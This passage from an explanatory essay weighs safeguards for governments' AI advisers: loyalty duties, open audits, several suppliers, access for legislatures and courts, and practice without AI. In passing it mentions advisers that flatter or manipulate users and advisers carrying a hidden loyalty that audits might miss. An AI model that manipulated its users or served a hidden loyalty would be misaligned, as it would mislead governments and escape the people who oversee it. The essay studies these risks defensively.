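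A developer could breach this duty without harming anyone, just as a trustee does wrong by investing a client's money in a venture the trustee profits from, even if the investment succeeds. This would be useful for political advice, because nobody would have to wait years to see whether a decision turned out badly before identifying a breach.

The duty addresses flattery and manipulation, and long experience in law and medicine shows that it is workable, but nobody has tested whether it would improve AI advice. Erickson expects honest advisers to lose some engagement in the short run. Lange's version could be a much greater burden, because developers still have difficulty keeping commercial measures of engagement out of an AI's training goals. They would also have to monitor conversations for harm that users can't see. Lange acknowledges that this monitoring gives developers power over users,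 which would be especially worrying if the user were a prime minister.

An adviser's loyalty to its user also needs limits, because an adviser with no other duties would be very useful to a general planning a coup. Erickson would let an adviser answer questions about vaping, since it should respect people's choices, but would have it warn of the risks. Goldhaber compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient's health rather than granting every wish and also has duties to public health.

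### Open audits and several suppliers

Open audits address trust lock-in and manipulation by letting people compare tools without relying on the tools' own advice. Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect how a tool works when people dispute whether it deserves trust. Public-interest groups without the money to build a leading tool could still afford to evaluate one. Lange would give reviewers access to the training data and the right to publish what they find, and exclude anyone with commercial ties to the developer.

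Outsiders noticed the changes to Grok without such access, but they would probably need access to find a hidden loyalty, and even then they might miss it. Audits can also expose trade secrets and private conversations. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI auditor that would read confidential records, report only its conclusions, then delete its copy of the data. The auditor would need to be extremely reliable, and people would need some reason to trust it.

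Buying advice from several suppliers protects a government if one supplier manipulates it or cuts off its access, as happened to foreign users of Mythos in June 2026. It offers less protection against mistakes that the suppliers share. Kim and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.65, at which five advisers are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Reducing the correlation to 0.3 would raise that to 2.3. A government should therefore look for advisers built in different ways, and include some people who work without AI. It would spend more on fees and staff time, and might have to use some less accurate advisers.

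### Access for legislatures, courts and opposition parties

Giving legislatures, courts and opposition parties strong AI advisers would help prevent any one group from having exclusive access to them. Forethought describes a tool that would read a constitution or charter, predict how people might abuse it and suggest safer rules. If the government alone had the tool, it could exploit a loophole before anyone else noticed. With the same tool, the opposition could propose a fix and judges could recognise the tactic.

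Giving a parliament access to the same model as the government is not enough if the government can afford to run it a thousand times more. The parliament would also need a computing budget.

Auditors and inspectors could also use AI to compare an institution's public claims with its internal records. Forethought gives the example of the British Post Office, whose Horizon IT scandal led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Earlier checks might have prevented many of them. But a false alarm could ruin an innocent official's reputation, and an institution with something to hide could tamper with its records. Nobody has shown that such tools would stop an abuse of power. Forethought suggests first trying them on public documents from past cases, such as the emails of the energy company Enron.

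### Regular practice without AI

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* proposes "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. In a ministry, for example, officials might regularly practise making decisions without AI. The colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether experts lose skills when they use AI, and researchers haven't established how much practice would preserve an official's judgment.

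Officials who practise working without AI on real decisions can make more mistakes. If they make mistakes in 5 per cent of cases with AI and 15 per cent without it, handling a tenth of their cases alone raises the overall error rate to 6 per cent. Practising on simulated crises and old cases with known outcomes takes only time. Some exercises should include AI advice with planted errors, because officials also need practice in overruling it.

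### Where the safeguards conflict

Suppose a government tests ten advisers, certifies the one with the best score and tells every ministry to use it. Each ministry may get better advice, but they will all share that adviser's mistakes. Certifying every adviser that meets a minimum standard would preserve some variety, although developers who train for the same test may still produce similar advisers.

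Wide access can spread dangerous abilities such as hacking, while access only through a company's website leaves users dependent on that company.

Confidentiality protects an opposition leader from a hostile government, but it also protects people plotting a coup. Forethought has recommended that AI systems alert independent people to coup plots, whereas Erickson would keep users' information private except in extraordinary circumstances such as criminal investigations. Neither rule works well everywhere, because an abusive government may use criminal investigations to attack its opponents. One compromise would be to monitor more strictly the few people who could seize power with AI's help, such as heads of state and the leaders of AI companies, and to give everyone else stronger privacy. The monitors would have to be independent of both the heads of state and the company leaders.

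Openness can also undermine tests, since developers can train on published questions. Testers could publish their methods and old questions while keeping the next set secret, but outsiders would then have to trust the testers until the questions came out.

### What companies and governments have adopted

American states have begun to regulate chatbots, but mainly to protect children and people who form relationships with them. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to make disclosures and reduce risks, and lets injured people sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A similar law in Washington state takes effect on 1 January 2027. It excludes systems used only for customer service or productivity, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026),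 so it would probably not apply to an official's work assistant.

Lawmakers have proposed some of the stronger safeguards. In June 2026, Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* still listed a 2025 North Carolina bill on a duty of loyalty as only introduced. California's SB 1119 proposed annual independent audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to an analysis for the state legislature.

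AI companies have adopted parts of several safeguards. They publish model cards, which describe a system's abilities and limits, but Lange thinks the companies' disclosure of later changes is underdeveloped. xAI published Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" incident. Google gave some outsiders early access to Gemini 4 Carbon, but it chose them to defend against hacking, so this early access does little to help a parliament keep up with a president.

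Governments could adopt some safeguards without new laws. A ministry could make flip tests and independent audits a condition of buying an AI adviser, and hold exercises without AI. Forethought suggests a pilot with an American inspector general, a watchdog who already has legal access to an agency's withheld documents. An AI tool would check whether the agency's reasons for withholding them were valid, and the documents would stay on the inspector general's systems.
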